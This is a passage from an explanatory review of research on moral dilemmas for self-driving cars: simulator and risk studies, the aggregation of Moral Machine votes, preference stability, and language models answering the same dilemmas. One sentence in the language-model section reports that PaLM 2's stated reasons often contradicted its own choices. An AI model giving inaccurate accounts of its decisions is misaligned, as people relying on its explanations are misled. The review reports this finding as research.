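Participants were also harsher towards the elderly in text than in realistic scenes, at least in the second experiment. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" alone conveys nothing about a person except age. They also mention that the difference may have arisen because some participants had trouble telling the elderly figures from the other adults.

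The researchers conclude that virtual reality and text measure much the same thing. That seems right for the direction of the preferences, but the evidence is weaker for their size. For example, the headset's estimated effect on the value placed on a child was an increase of 1.0, but the plausible range, from a fall of 2.3 to a rise of 4.4, includes both no difference and a substantial one.

A more basic limit on what this agreement can show is that every format forces a choice. A driver in the simulator has to end up in one lane or the other, just as a visitor to the website has to click on one of the pictures. If the forced choice distorts people's views about equality, it will do so in all of these formats, and the results will still agree.

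The simulator results give an upper limit on how many people ignored age in their own driving. About 10% of Bergmann and colleagues' participants hit the child. People who ignored age would have done so about half of the time, so at most about 20% of participants could have ignored it. When the choice was between adults and elderly people, the maximum is 56%. Like the website's figures, these limits don't show how many people want cars to take age into account.

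In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) added a "no preference" button to eight car dilemmas so that respondents didn't have to choose. They also drew the scenes more realistically, varied whether respondents saw them as a driver, a pedestrian or an observer, and gave some people a time limit. They report that such changes led to different outcomes, and they doubt that the results of earlier surveys generalise. Their time limit was 15 seconds, about what people needed anyway and far longer than any driver would have.

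Viewpoint may affect people's judgments of driverless cars less than their judgments of human drivers. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, participants judged whether a car should swerve when the choice was between its occupants' lives and those of pedestrians. They judged self-driving cars in much the same way whether they took the viewpoint of an occupant, a pedestrian or an onlooker, but their judgments of human drivers depended on the viewpoint. This is some reason for caution about simulators in which participants steer, because people may judge themselves by different standards than they would a machine.

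### Odds instead of certain death

The participants in Bergmann and colleagues' simulator never saw anyone die, so they could not be sure whether a collision would kill. The researchers used the kneeling man to test whether this mattered, reasoning that a collision would hurt him more because his head was lower. Participants favoured him over a standing adult, and the child's advantage fell from about 90% against a standing adult to 79% against him. This fits the idea that people consider how likely someone is to be badly hurt, although some participants may have just felt sorry for a man on his knees.

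de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, studied injury risk in four experiments in which people programmed a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk affected the choice in important ways.

Probabilities also change what people think of swerving. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, an AV could stay in its lane or swerve, and either might lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants learned how likely each collision was, and others learned only that it could happen. Preferences varied considerably with the odds when people knew them, and varied less when they didn't. The results suggest people regard staying in the lane and braking hard as a reasonable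 default, even when it does not minimise the expected harm.

In the second experiment, participants judged the AV's decision after it had hit someone. Bad outcomes and hindsight affected their opinion of swerving more than their opinion of staying in the lane. A manufacturer might therefore find it easier to defend a car that braked and hit someone than one that swerved and hit someone else.

Staying on course was one of the weakest preferences on the Moral Machine, winning only 53% of contests. This does not contradict what Meder and colleagues found, because the Moral Machine removed two reasons to stay in the lane. A real car can nearly always slow down, but the Moral Machine's car had no brakes, so staying in the lane could not reduce the harm. Real software also has to guess what a swerve would do, whereas respondents knew exactly. The weak preference for staying on course is therefore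 a poor guide to what people want in traffic.

### How a car can distribute risk without choosing a victim

How a car drives can affect who gets hurt even when no crash is imminent. Suppose an empty AV is driving between two cars, with one person in the car on its right and four in the car on its left. A collision with either car is extremely unlikely but would kill everyone in that car. The closer the AV drives to a car, the more likely it is to hit it. The table gives invented figures for a million such trips.

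| Position of the AV | Collisions with the one-person car | Collisions with the four-person car | All collisions | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Nearer the one-person car | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Very near the one-person car | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 5 |

The middle position causes the fewest collisions and exposes all five people to the same risk. Moving a little to the right causes more collisions but fewer deaths, because more of the collisions involve only one person. It also doubles the risk to the person driving alone and halves the risk to each of the other four. Further to the right, the extra collisions cancel out the lives saved.

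On any single trip, there is almost certainly no collision, and the car never decides to kill anybody. Over millions of trips, though, its position in the lane affects who dies. Engineers often define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, and *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* does the same.

The idea has already reached the car industry. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe patents from Google, and later its successor Waymo, in which a car could compare possible actions by multiplying the size of each risk by its probability and adding the results. Another Google patent covers a car's position within its lane. The car could keep further from a truck for its own safety, even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other side, or it could leave more room for vulnerable road users. These patents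 show that the companies considered such methods, but they aren't evidence that their cars use them.

Choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths is itself a moral choice. Krügel and Uhl compare a one-in-two chance that one person dies with a one-in-three chance that two people die. A car that minimises expected deaths would choose the first, because it has 0.5 expected deaths and the second has about 0.67. But someone who cares most about avoiding any death would choose the second, because it raises the chance that nobody dies from one half to two thirds. Ordinary trolley problems don't raise this question because they leave out probability.

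### What people do with a slider

Krügel and Uhl had asked in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (2022) whether a car should make accidents as unlikely as possible or balance their likelihood against their severity. For the 2024 study, they gave a version of the lane problem to 1,807 Germans, a sample representative of the population by age, gender and region. Each participant saw one traffic situation and moved a self-driving car to any of 99 positions between two other road users. Participants read in the instructions that a collision was very unlikely, became more likely as the gap shrank, and would kill everyone involved. Red bars showed the risk on each side.

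When both of the other cars had one occupant, participants left the AV almost exactly in the middle. When one car had more, they moved the AV towards the emptier car, by about two positions for each extra person. With five people in one car and one in the other, that comes to roughly nine positions out of 99. On average, people accepted somewhat more collisions in return for less severe ones, but stayed fairly close to the middle. The average doesn't show whether most people moved the AV slightly or a minority moved it a long way.

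Participants did much the same when asked to imagine sitting in the AV themselves, even though leaving the middle raises the passenger's own risk (from 2 in a million to 2.5 in the table above). To check that people had understood this, Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back, and 99 out of 108 correctly answered that the middle was safest for the AV.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when a sacrifice is a small risk than when it is certain death. They compare this to entering a burning building to save a child, which more people would do if they had a chance of getting out. The social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found might therefore be milder in ordinary traffic. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because the earlier survey asked people which car they would buy, and this one only asked them to move a picture. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the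 experiment with participants who lose money whenever their car crashes.

The preference for saving more lives therefore persists when outcomes are risky rather than certain, but it is weaker. The people in the German study's cars were identical, so the study did not test the personal features in the Moral Machine, such as age, gender and status. Its results don't show, for example, whether anyone would want a car to leave an extra ten centimetres of space on a child's side of the road.

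Countries may also agree more about risk than about victims. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries and found very similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority departed from the principle of simply minimizing the chance of an accident. The Moral Machine also found that countries agreed on the direction of most preferences, but its sample of 130 countries could show more variation than a sample of eight.

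### Judging how others drive

All of these experiments still involve at least a possible death. Most driving decisions have lower stakes, such as whether to stop at a yellow light. In *Goodness behind a wheel* (September 2026), Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues studied how people judge these everyday decisions. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the traffic rules, and whether a minor collision followed. In one story, a parent who is either caring or abusive is rushing a child to school. The parent either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red, and then either arrives on time or has a small accident.

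In the first experiment, 457 professional ethicists rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. About half read the stories and the rest watched animated videos of them. In the second, 146 students watched videos on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the better version of each factor. The students' figures are for how acceptable they personally found the behaviour.

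| Better version of each factor | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Obeying the rules | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| No collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

Good character was the only factor that clearly raised the ratings in all three columns. Obeying the rules also made a clear difference in each column, but the ethicists who read the stories preferred drivers who broke the rules. The researchers had not expected this and can't fully explain it. They suggest that readers may have seen the violations as trivial or imagined circumstances that excused them.

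The format mattered much more here than in Sütfeld and colleagues' crash dilemmas, possibly because a crash dilemma contains only a few facts, which are equally clear in words or pictures. An everyday story contains more, and a video of a parent abusing a child may distract the viewer from a dented bumper. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that they made the drivers very good or very bad, which may have exaggerated the influence of character.

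The drivers were also human. A driverless car cannot be a child abuser, and it is not obvious what its character would be. The researchers suggest that people may read character into the way a car brakes, accelerates or gives way at a junction, but they have not yet tested this. They have shown that people judging a driver rely heavily on information the Moral Machine left out. Its respondents learned a lot about the victims but nothing about how the car had been driving before its brakes failed.

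The ethicists' moral theories did not detectably affect their judgments. Those who leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, did not give the collision noticeably more weight than the others did. Cecchini and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that people with different theories could agree on how a car should drive. But it may only mean that little was at stake, since the major moral theories seldom disagree about what a driver should do at a yellow light.

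In a smaller study, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025) looked at how people react when a machine makes the choice. They recorded the electrical brain activity of 34 people who viewed Moral Machine pictures, made their own choice, saw what the researchers presented as an AI's decision, and rated how acceptable that decision was.

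The 34 participants' choices mostly matched the original results. They preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, more people over fewer, and humans over pets. They showed no significant preference for staying on course, but 34 people are too few to reliably detect a 53% to 47% split.

When the AI's decision differed from their own, participants rated it as much less acceptable, and two of their brain responses grew stronger. One came about a third of a second after the decision appeared, and the other between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds after. Researchers associate both with how significant something is to the person seeing it, so the recordings show that people quickly register a disagreement that matters to them. This adds little to what the participants had already said in their ratings, and it doesn't show which decision was right.

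Bertheau and colleagues hope such signals could one day help a car adapt to its passengers without asking them questions. That might work for driving style, but in a crash it would come too late, because a car at 50 km/h travels more than twelve metres in nine tenths of a second. The car would also be adapting only to its passengers' views, not to those of the pedestrian in front of it.

### Whether rare cases need a rule

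Many engineers and lawyers think the debate is a distraction. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told *Nature*'s news service that real vehicles will seldom have to choose between two types of people, and that he might as well worry about how automated cars will deal with asteroid strikes (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

Tolmeijer and colleagues add that a real emergency unfolds over time, with uncertain information and more than two options, and that a car may not recognise who is in front of it quickly enough to apply a rule about victims. They also cite the safety concern that attention to crash dilemmas may draw effort away from ordinary driving. Another is that, because developers train much of a car's behaviour rather than programming it explicitly, forcing a particular response in a very rare case could make the car behave worse in common ones.

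Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare the dilemmas are. Drivers who die in a crash can't report that they faced one, and survivors may not have noticed. More importantly, they argue that the right rule doesn't depend on how often it applies, and that people need to agree in advance on what the car should do whether the cases are "rare, very rare, or extremely rare".

This reply is half right. A car in such a situation will do something, and always braking and staying in its lane is also a rule. Bergmann and colleagues make the same point against people who think this policy avoids the moral question. The rule also applies to a whole fleet. For *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts, most of whom had worked directly on developing AVs. One observed that human drivers would all decide differently in a dilemma, while every car with the same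 software would do the same thing. Another welcomed the need to write the decision in code, because it would force society to spell out its principles.

But how often dilemmas occur does matter when deciding how elaborate the rule should be. Even if we need some rule, it may not need to distinguish between children and pensioners. Suppose a real dilemma comes up once in a billion kilometres, and software that ranks potential victims causes one needless swerve every hundred million. The software would cause ten needless swerves for every dilemma it resolved, and a simpler rule would probably save more lives. These figures are invented, but anyone defending a complicated rule would need to know the real ones.

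The other common reply is that the cases are unrealistic on purpose. Researchers remove the uncertainty, the brakes and the third option to isolate the effect of one factor. This is a good defence of the Moral Machine as psychology, but using the results to design a car also requires assuming that people will treat the factor the same way once everything else is put back. The experiments on risk test that assumption, with mixed results. People still preferred to save more lives, but they seemed less reluctant to accept danger as passengers, and staying in the lane became more attractive.

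### What crash records can settle

Data from real fleets could in principle settle how unusual these choices are. The review *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists errors of perception and classification as the main ways deployed AVs fail. It also reports that Waymo's published data suggest its cars have much lower rates of injury and property damage than human drivers.

Both findings suggest that the Moral Machine poorly represents how driverless cars harm people. In its scenarios, the car identifies everyone correctly and has no good options. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian, or mistakes her for something else, may have missed a good option. Better sensors or software might have helped her, but a better rule about whom to spare would not have. If most failures are of this kind, crash dilemmas account for little of the harm.

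Neither finding rules out that some documented crash came close to a Moral Machine choice. A crash rate doesn't describe what else the car could have done, and a list of common failures leaves out uncommon ones. To identify such a case, an investigator would have to show that the car could no longer stop in time but could still take at least two paths, that it would have hit someone different on each, and that the software had detected this while the car could still steer. A collision with a single pedestrian would not qualify if the next lane was empty.

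This should be easier to check with driverless cars than with human drivers, because the cars' sensors record what was around them. The recordings could also reveal dilemmas that ended without a crash, which collision counts miss, and how often a car had to choose between two small risks, which Krügel and Uhl expect to be the far more common problem.

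## Turning millions of votes into one decision rule

A car that had to choose between two groups would have only a fraction of a second, so someone would have to turn people's answers into a rule beforehand. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a rule from 18,254,285 Moral Machine answers by 1,303,778 people. Philosophers have never agreed on principles that a programmer could write down, so the researchers instead based decisions on votes predicted by a statistical model of each person. They meant the system as a last resort, for cases where the car cannot technically avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

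### From answers to a choice in four steps

The researchers first collect the answers. They describe each outcome with 23 numbers that record whether the people affected are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of the twenty character types, and the total number of characters.

The second step fits a separate model to each voter. The model multiplies each of the 23 numbers by its own weight and adds the results to get a score for each outcome, much like the utility model of Agrawal and colleagues. It then uses a formula based on the bell curve, instead of softmax, to turn the difference in scores into a probability. If one outcome scores 0.5 higher than the other, the voter has a 69% chance of choosing it, and if it scores 1 higher, the chance is 84%.

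The third step is to average the weights of all 1.3 million voters. The fourth step happens in the car, where the software uses the averaged weights to score each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose the car must kill either a jaywalking boy or an elderly man crossing legally. The table shows invented weights that three voters might give to saving each of them.

| Voter | Boy | Elderly man | Jaywalking | Boy's lead |
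|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Cara | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Average | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The averaged model saves the boy, although two of the three voters lean towards saving the man, because Ann's weights are large enough to outweigh the other two voters' weights. In this kind of model, large weights mean that a voter's answers are predictable, so someone who follows a rule without exception has more influence than someone who hesitates.

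### What the guarantee covers

Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule hardly matters for their system. The option with the highest averaged score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option because voters have moved it up their rankings. Such rules include the Borda count and the ordinary method of counting first choices.

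They also prove that under the Borda count and one other common voting rule, the winner stays the same if the car finds that a losing option isn't available.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to the votes that the *averaged* model would generate. Those votes come from an imaginary population in which everyone has the same weights and votes differ only by chance. Voting rules give different results mostly when voters fall into camps with different priorities, and the averaging in the third step removed those camps. The guarantee therefore can't show that the average is fair to the real camps.

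### What 98% accuracy means

The researchers checked how often the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote in 3,000 test dilemmas. To simulate the votes, they drew voters at random, used each voter's fitted model to rank the options, and found the winner by Borda count. They report an accuracy of 98.2% for dilemmas with two options, falling to 95.1% for dilemmas with ten. These figures are not the share of human answers that the system predicts correctly.

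In the example above, the simulated votes would favour the boy by 54% to 46%, so the averaged model would count as accurate. The two methods can disagree when a few voters have very large weights. If Ann favoured the boy by 3 and the others each favoured the man by 1, the averaged model would save the boy, but the man would win the simulated vote by 56% to 44%. The high accuracy shows that such disagreements are rare and that averaging is a good shortcut for polling 1.3 million models.

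The figure doesn't measure how well those models describe the voters. Each voter gave about 14 answers, fewer than the number of weights, so many different sets of weights would usually fit those answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this step only on invented voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, 20 features and 30 answers each, the fitted models led to the right winner among five options 74.6% of the time. With 100 answers each, they did so 88.2% of the time. Real voters answered far fewer questions, but there were far more of them, and errors in individual models partly cancel out in the average, so the averaged weights are probably much more reliable than any one voter's.

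### Borrowing from the group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a better way to estimate one person's weights from a handful of answers. They replaced the twenty characters with more general features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor", which gave 18 weights per person. An answer about a female doctor then also helps predict an answer about a female athlete.

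They also assumed that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, follow a bell curve around the group's average. This type of model, called hierarchical Bayesian, estimates the group's average and each person's weights at the same time. The fewer answers a person has given, the closer their estimated weights stay to the group's average.

Suppose the group's average weight for youth is +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people, and one visitor's answers alone give an estimate of −1 with a standard error of 1. In the simplest version of such a model, her answers get 20% of the influence and the group's average gets 80%, so the estimate is +0.6. If she gave sixteen times as many answers, the proportions would reverse and the estimate would be −0.6.

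The model also learns which weights tend to go together. People who value babies highly will probably value pregnant women highly too, so a person's answer about one helps predict their answer about the other.

Kim and colleagues tested the model by using visitors' first eight answers to predict their remaining five, in samples of 4 to 128 people. The hierarchical model outperformed both the models that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each person separately. Its predictions improved as the sample grew, whereas the model that treated people separately could not use other people's answers.

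The method works well for prediction but is awkward for giving people a vote. The visitor in the example disagrees with her group, yet after eight answers the model would assign her the group's vote. A single bell curve also describes a divided population badly, because it puts most people in the middle even if nobody is there. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated populations whose weights did not follow a bell curve and found that a neural network predicted their choices better than the bell-curve model did. But the network learned only the group's tendencies, and adjusting it with eight answers from a particular person made no significant difference.

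### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel, which gives them a reason to overstate it. Suppose voters could report their own weight for keeping the car on course, on a scale from −1 to 1. The true weight is +0.2 for 60% of them and −0.8 for the other 40%. If everyone is honest, the average is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.2

and the car swerves whenever the outcomes are otherwise equal. The minority wins because it cares more. If both groups exaggerate as much as the scale allows, the average is

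0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

which is exactly what the majority wanted. Neither group can now do better by changing its report. The exact match depends on the numbers, since a majority that wanted +0.5 would also have to settle for +0.2. But the majority would still decide whether the car swerved.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) proves a more general result with a somewhat different model. It represents each group's weights as an arrow and gives all arrows the same length, because only the direction of the average affects the car's choices. Groups therefore can't exaggerate by reporting bigger numbers, but they can point their arrow further away from the other group's. The model has just two groups, everyone in a group agrees, and the dilemmas are spread evenly over all directions.

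Even with honest voters, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed dilemmas. The table shows results calculated from the paper's formula.

| Dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 39% | 18% |
| Half | 37% | 16% |
| Two thirds | 34% | 12% |
| Five sixths | 26% | 6% |

The minority loses most heavily when the groups disagree most, which is when it most needs protection. In the example with +0.2 and −0.8, honest averaging favoured the minority. Here the arrows have equal length however strongly each group feels, so the minority can't win by caring more.

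Strategic voting makes matters worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can tilt its own arrow so that the average points exactly where the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium, where neither group would gain by changing its report alone. If the groups are similar in size and nearly opposite in their views, no equilibrium exists. For a 40% minority, this happens when the groups disagree on more than about 77% of dilemmas.

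Despite these results, strategic voting probably didn't distort the Moral Machine data. Visitors had little reason to think that their answers would affect how cars drive, and they chose between pictures instead of reporting weights. People would have a reason to vote strategically if a government announced that it would use such a vote. They could then exaggerate by answering every dilemma according to the one feature they cared about most, since consistent answers produce larger weights.

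### Medians and random voters

Taking the median would remove the reward for exaggeration. For each feature, the system would sort all the voters' weights and use the middle one. In the example, that is +0.2, and it stays +0.2 if the minority reports −1. But with two groups, the majority wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues point out that this might be considered worse than averaging.

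Another option is to pick one voter at random and use that person's weights. A 40% minority then has a 40% chance of getting its way, and nobody has a reason to lie, because a voter's report matters only if the draw selects that voter. But economists have called the method "unattractive", since it leaves a great deal to chance and ignores everyone else. Drawing a new voter for each dilemma would give the minority about 40% of the disputes over time, whereas a single draw for a whole fleet would let one voter decide all of them.

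Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile groups with conflicting values, and suggest that people also need a chance to debate them.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

All these methods assume that a voter has a preference to report. Psychologists can check this by asking the same question again, but the Moral Machine was not designed to do that. The best evidence comes from studies in which people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney.

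In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people 60 such choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices came up in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers analysed data from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. When nearly everyone agreed on the answer, people repeated their usual answer about 99% of the time or more. On the controversial choices in the second study, they gave a different answer from their usual one 12% to 14% of the time, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

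The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of two sessions by the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible choices, only somewhat more than the 73% for models of two different people. Even models of an artificial decider who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89%, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers.

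Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and their answers were less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Moral Machine, where visitors took longer over dilemmas that were close calls under the model. This makes weights harder to fit, because answers to close calls are the most informative about a person's priorities but also the least reliable. Some people may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case switching between them is consistent.

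In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to the same choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Individual models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for stable people. In most tests, predictions for this unstable group also got worse as more time passed since training.

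Some participants relied more over time on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought. A system should ignore the change if they were tired and adopt it if they had thought it through, but their choices alone aren't enough to tell which. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study, found that when researchers asked participants for their reasons, some changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count.

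People's answers to trolley problems show instability similar to that of their answers about kidney patients. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment about sacrificing some people to save others. At the rates in the kidney studies, one to three of a typical visitor's 14 answers would change if the visitor played the same session again. That would make a personal model, such as one for the owner of a particular car, quite unreliable.

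The effect on an average over a million people should be much smaller. In one of the kidney choices, participants picked the first patient 52.9% of the time, and Boerstler and colleagues argue that instability makes this narrow lead hard to trust. But if supporters of both patients change their minds equally often, the majority looks smaller but isn't reversed. A true majority of 54% would show up as about 53%. The small number of participants is a better reason to doubt the result.

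### A prediction, a compromise or a moral standard

The models of individual voters predict their choices, so anyone can test the models by asking those voters more questions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Many participants answered as many as 100 questions each, and the models of these participants predicted about 90% of their choices. The best models of the pooled Moral Machine answers predict only about 77%.

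The averaged weights are harder to test, because they may not describe anyone. Averaging is only one of several ways to compromise between the voters, and a median or a random draw would settle the same disputes differently. A compromise has more authority when the voters have a stake in the result. The charity's voters were its donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, whereas the Moral Machine's were whoever came across the website.

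The case for treating the result as a moral standard relies on errors cancelling out. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from hasty or poorly informed answers to disappear in the average. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) cites the classic contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and their average came very close. But the ox had a true weight that anyone could check on a scale, and the paper argues that treating morality the same way is a category error. Even someone who believes in moral truths should be cautious, because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If most visitors share a bias towards executives, a million more answers will measure that bias more precisely without removing it.

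*A Word on Machine Ethics* was a response to Delphi, a language model that applied the same approach to everyday life. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe the model in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of situations described in ordinary words. Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It matched people's judgments on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. Jiang and colleagues call the model descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say, and they acknowledge that it has biases and gives inconsistent answers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* objects that the average judgment often reflects the majority's view, which can be wrong. Its example is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population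 shares in some parts of Europe.

The Moral Machine team faced a similar charge of confusing description with advice. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that Awad presented the experiment as purely descriptive, but a month later proposed with Dsouza and Rahwan to automate decisions using its data. That order is wrong, because the voting system was the first published use of the data. But the tension is real, since Awad and Dsouza also deny recommending the data for real vehicles. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related point about Kim and colleagues' model, whose "utilities" measure what people prefer, not what is morally valuable.

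Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the system needs more than votes, and they would like to add ethical and legal principles over time and use the vote only where those principles give no answer. They also ask whether a car should take gender and profession into account at all, a question that forced choices can't settle.

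## How language models answer the same dilemmas

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from ordinary text, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system learned from people's answers to the dilemmas. The models were not built to decide whom a car should kill, but researchers have tested them on the Moral Machine's dilemmas, partly because the car industry was looking into using language models in vehicles and partly because the models' answers can be compared with people's.

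### Nine AMCEs and one distance

For *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Takemoto wrote a program that generated up to 50,000 dilemmas using the Moral Machine's procedures and described each one in words. The prompt asked which case was better for autonomous driving, and the model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto then calculated nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for each model with the Moral Machine team's code.

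He summed up the gap between a model and people in one number, the Euclidean distance:

distance = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's AMCE − people's AMCE)²)

In a later test, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an AMCE of about 0.2 for sparing the young and 0.8 for sparing legal crossers, compared with about 0.5 and 0.4 for people. The differences are −0.3 and +0.4, so the distance on these two factors alone is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Squaring removes the signs, so a preference weaker than people's counts the same as one that is stronger by the same amount.

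Takemoto first tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The two GPT models' choices were closest to people's. PaLM 2's were furthest away and slightly favoured smaller groups over larger ones. Its explanations were a poor guide to its choices. When Takemoto asked for reasons, its stated reason was often that fewer people would die, even when it had just sacrificed the larger group or when both groups were the same size.

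### What 52 models chose

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) is the largest published comparison of individual preferences. It covers 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma, each tested on 5,000 to 50,000 dilemmas. The table gives approximate AMCEs for two families. Some human figures are ranges because the paper gives slightly different values in different passages.

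| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.6 to 0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Female over male | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Like people, most of the larger models chose to spare humans over pets and to save more lives, but they did so more often. An AMCE of 0.9 means sparing the humans in 95% of contests, compared with about 80% for people. Many models also spared the less fit over the fit, the reverse of the public's preference. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus did this more strongly, with AMCEs of about −0.5 for fitness. Their AMCEs for status were about −0.3, which means they spared the lower-status side in roughly 65% of contests. They also spared women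 over men far more often than people did, with AMCEs of 0.7.

Newer versions of a model did not always match human judgments more closely. The distance between Claude Sonnet's judgments and people's fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, but the distance for the small Llama 3 model doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 when Meta updated it to version 3.1.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto worry that the models apply moral principles too rigidly. But they are comparing single models with an average over millions of people who disagree. A person who always saves humans over pets has an AMCE of 1 for species, and nobody would call that person rigid for it. The human figure of 0.6 is lower because it also includes people who chose differently. To show that models are more extreme than people, researchers would have to compare them with individuals who had each answered many dilemmas.

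### How close is close?

To show how large or small the reported distances are, the table compares some of them with distances calculated for imaginary respondents from the approximate human figures.

| Respondent | Distance from people's averages |
|---|---|
| Copies people but ignores status | 0.3 |
| Copies people but ignores age, gender, fitness and status | 0.6 |
| GPT-4, various versions | 0.6 to 0.8 |
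| Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Always spares humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, otherwise picks at random | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Picks at random every time | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2, two smallest versions | about 2 |

The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-source ones, so a typical open-source model was no closer to people's judgments than random choice would be. Claude 3 Opus was no closer either, but in its case this was because it had strong preferences, several of which went against the public's. A large distance can therefore mean either that a model has no preferences or that its preferences differ from people's.

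Cultural differences can't explain gaps of this size. Judging from the spread of the country figures, even a country at the far end of the range on all nine factors would be only about 0.5 from the worldwide average. All 52 models were further away than that.

The distance is also a questionable measure of *moral* alignment. A model that gives no weight to age, gender, fitness or status can never score below about 0.6, however well it matches people on everything else. To get closer, it must weigh at least one of these factors, for example by preferring executives to homeless people or athletes to large people. Yet the Moral Machine's users most often chose equality on status and fitness when they could answer with sliders, and large majorities in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted cars to ignore both. The distance therefore counts equal treatment on those two factors against a model, even though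 people favoured it when they had the option.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) say that their test set describes human judgments and does not prescribe how systems should act. But they also call the human answers the "ground truth for alignment", and a reader who sees only the scores will probably assume that a model closer to the human answers is better.

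### Size and reasoning

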